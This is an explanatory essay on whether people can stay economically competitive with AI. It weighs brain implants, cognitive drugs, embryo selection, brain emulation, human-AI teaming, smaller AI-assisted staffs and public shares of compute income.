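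Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and had worked with more than 30 by November, when US regulators allowed it to start a larger trial meant to support an application for approval. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stresses that the device is still experimental. People with paralysis could benefit enormously, and Card's participant has kept a full-time job, but healthy office workers have much less to gain. People type 51 words a minute on average, according to The New York Times. An implant might make an average typist somewhat faster, but expert typing and dictation are faster still and don't require brain surgery. Even if a future implant doubled a worker's output, AI developers could match that gain by doubling their compute, which at recent rates takes them less than a year.

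### Drugs and embryo selection

Existing drugs only slightly improve healthy adults' performance on cognitive tests. A 2020 meta-analysis by Roberts and colleagues found that methylphenidate (Ritalin) raised scores by about 0.21 standard deviations and modafinil by about 0.12. On an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, these would be gains of about 3 and 2 points.

Choosing among embryos could have a larger effect, but only on the next generation. Parents using in vitro fertilisation could have several embryos tested and implant the one with the best genetic score for intelligence. Karavani and colleagues (2019) estimated that picking the best of ten embryos would raise a child's expected IQ by about 2.5 points. The gain is small because genetic scores predict intelligence poorly and siblings share much of their DNA. Better scores would help more. In 2014 Shulman and the philosopher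 Nick Bostrom estimated the gain with much better genetic prediction:

| Selection | Expected gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 embryos | 4 |
| Best of 10 | 12 |
| Best of 100 | 19 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24 |

Each tenfold increase in embryos adds less than the one before. Shulman and Bostrom also considered growing eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells, which would let a laboratory select embryos over several generations before any child was born. They thought this might eventually add far more than 24 points, although nobody had done it with human cells when they wrote.

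A society whose members' IQs were 12 points higher would surely be richer and make more discoveries. But a child conceived in 2027 would start work in the late 2040s. Even if compute doubled only every two years, far slower than it does now, it would have grown about a thousandfold by then. Each enhanced person would also still need to be raised and educated, and could do only one job at a time.

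### Copying a human mind

Brain emulation would remove the limit of one brain per person. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson imagines engineers scanning people's brains in fine detail and running working models of them on computers, which he calls "ems". An em has the memories, knowledge and skills of the person scanned, and can do the same jobs. An owner of computers could copy an em as easily as any other software, so the supply of trained human minds would grow with the hardware. Ems could also run faster on faster hardware, and Hanson expects a typical em to think about a thousand times as fast as a person.

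Copying would also drive down their pay. Suppose an emulated engineer does work worth $75 an hour and the hardware costs $10 an hour to run. Anyone who runs another copy makes $65 an hour, so investors keep adding copies until the engineer's wage falls to about $10. If the hardware gets cheaper, the wage falls again. In Hanson's account, most ems therefore earn little more than it costs to run them, and most are copies of only a few hundred exceptionally productive people. Ordinary humans can't compete with ems, so they retire. Those who own part of the economy, which doubles every few weeks or months, live well.

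Whether this counts as humans staying competitive depends on whether an em is a human. If it is, human minds would still do the work, and they would earn just enough to keep running. Few of the people reading about ems today would be among them. Someone whose copy has a job does not have the job herself, and she earns money from it only if she owns rights in the copy. Those rights would be worth little unless she was better at the work than nearly everyone else who had been scanned, because employers could run someone else's copy instead.

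Ems would also have to compete with ordinary AI, which doesn't need to imitate a brain and will probably be able to do the same jobs sooner and for less money. Carlsmith cites workshop participants who thought emulation would probably require 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Even the lowest figure would take a thousand H100s at full speed, which would cost $2,740 an hour at the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 each. If chips keep getting about 30% more cost-effective each year, that cost will take about 14 years to fall to $75 an hour. At the highest figure, it would take about 75 years. Scanning is also far from what emulation would need. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many, and a wiring map alone doesn't show how strong each connection is.

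### Is a person with AI better than AI alone?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, covered 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two, people or AI, working alone.

The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people did better, adding AI improved on their results by 0.46 standard deviations. In one bird-identification experiment, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Where the AI did better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 standard deviations. In a test of spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the two together 69%. Teams did relatively better at creating things such as text and images than at making decisions,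 though few experiments involved creating things.

A simple calculation helps explain the pattern. A person who reviews an AI's answers corrects some mistakes but also changes some right answers to wrong ones:

team accuracy = AI accuracy × (1 − share of right answers spoiled) + AI error rate × share of errors corrected

Suppose a person reviewing an AI's answers corrects 60% of the wrong ones but also changes 5% of the right ones to wrong. If the AI is right 73% of the time, her review raises accuracy to 86%. If the AI is right 99% of the time, her review lowers accuracy to about 95%. She does more harm than good once the AI is more than about 92% accurate, even though she is as skilled as before. To remain useful as the AI improves, she has to get better at recognizing when its answers are already right.

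Vaccaro and her colleagues collected experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, so most tested systems far weaker than today's. Later studies of language models found the same problem. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors who could use GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on diagnostic cases, compared with 74% for doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In Merali's 2025 experiment, people also made the strongest model's analytical work worse. Models have improved since, which makes it harder for a person to add anything on short, self-contained tasks like these.

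On longer projects, however, a competent person using an AI model should still beat the model alone, because none of the models that Epoch AI tried in late 2026 could be trusted with its researchers' work. The person can notice that an experiment has failed, or find out what a client wanted. Chess went through a similar stage. In a 2005 tournament, two amateurs with ordinary computers beat grandmasters and strong programs, but chess programs have since become so good that a human partner has little to contribute in a normal game. Human partners may stay useful for longer in most jobs, where the goal isn't fixed by rules as it is in chess.

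### Ten people where there were thirty-five

A team of people with AI can outperform AI alone and still employ far fewer people than before. The economist Jason Furman chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers from 2013 to early 2017, when it had a staff of about 35. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council did then. In October he caused an argument by saying that, if he had to choose, he would take today's AI systems rather than 20 of the staff. He now thinks he may have understated his case.

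Furman expects AI to do most of the council's analysis and drafting, but people would still brief the president, testify to Congress, talk to the press, and argue with economists inside and outside the government. He was a junior member of the council's staff in the 1990s, and he thinks AI directed by the senior economists could do 95% of that job.

In this account, a job is safer if it depends on dealing with other people, whatever the worker's seniority or talent. Furman thinks that junior staff at the National Economic Council, another White House body, are probably safer than some senior economists at the Council of Economic Advisers, because the junior staff spend much of their time running meetings and building coalitions. A staff member who persuades a senator is useful as long as senators are human and want to hear from a human.

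Furman knows the organisation well, but he calls his essay opinionated and says it contains almost no data. He has not run a council with ten people. The general idea has some experimental support. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) gave 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble real product-development problems and found that individuals using AI did about as well as two-person teams without it.

If ten people do the work of 35, each is three and a half times as productive. The other 25 keep their jobs only if the government wants three and a half times as much economic advice. It might want somewhat more because each analysis would cost less, but the president would have no more time to read it.

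### Living from a share of the compute

People who can't sell their labour can live off assets, as many retired people do. Anyone with savings can buy shares in chip makers and cloud companies. But the richest tenth of American households hold roughly nine-tenths of household-owned shares, according to the Federal Reserve, and people whose wages have already collapsed will have nothing to invest. Most proposals would therefore give the public a stake in AI or a claim on its profits.

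In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed taxing large companies 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares, and taxing private land at the same rate. A national fund would distribute the proceeds to every adult citizen, and he thought each could receive about $13,500 a year within a decade. In 2024 he floated "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a share of an advanced model's computing capacity to use, sell or give away. Under the Windfall Clause, a 2020 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, AI companies would promise in advance to give away a rising share of their profits if these became very large relative to the world economy.

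An equal share of today's compute would not be worth much. If the world's 8.2 billion people divided up the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 and rented them out around the clock:

$2.74 × 8,760 hours = about $24,000 a year for each H100

20 million ÷ 8.2 billion = 1/410 of an H100 each

$24,000 ÷ 410 = about $59 a year

This is before paying for electricity. An income of $10,000 a year would take about 170 times as much compute at the same rent, and an oversupply of chips would lower that rent. Compute may not be the best thing to own. In the example based on Barnett's equation, where land was scarce, land rents grew 500-fold as AI workers multiplied. A fund that also owned land and energy, or taxed them as Altman suggests, would protect people better than one that held only chips.

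The usual objection is that owning compute doesn't make a person able to compete, because the chips produce just as much if the owner does nothing. Giving people compute instead of cash changes this only if they can direct their agents better than the agents could direct themselves. In that case they earn extra for their judgement, which again raises the question of whether a person adds anything to AI. Otherwise they collect the same rent as any other owner.

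People who live on income from compute instead of wages lose bargaining power, which matters even to those who would happily give up work. Nurses can strike, and a hospital that needs them has to respond. Someone who owns one eight-billionth of the world's compute has nothing to withhold, and depends on the courts and other voters to keep the payments coming. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. In 2016 the state had a budget deficit, and the governor cut that year's dividend roughly in half, to $1,022.
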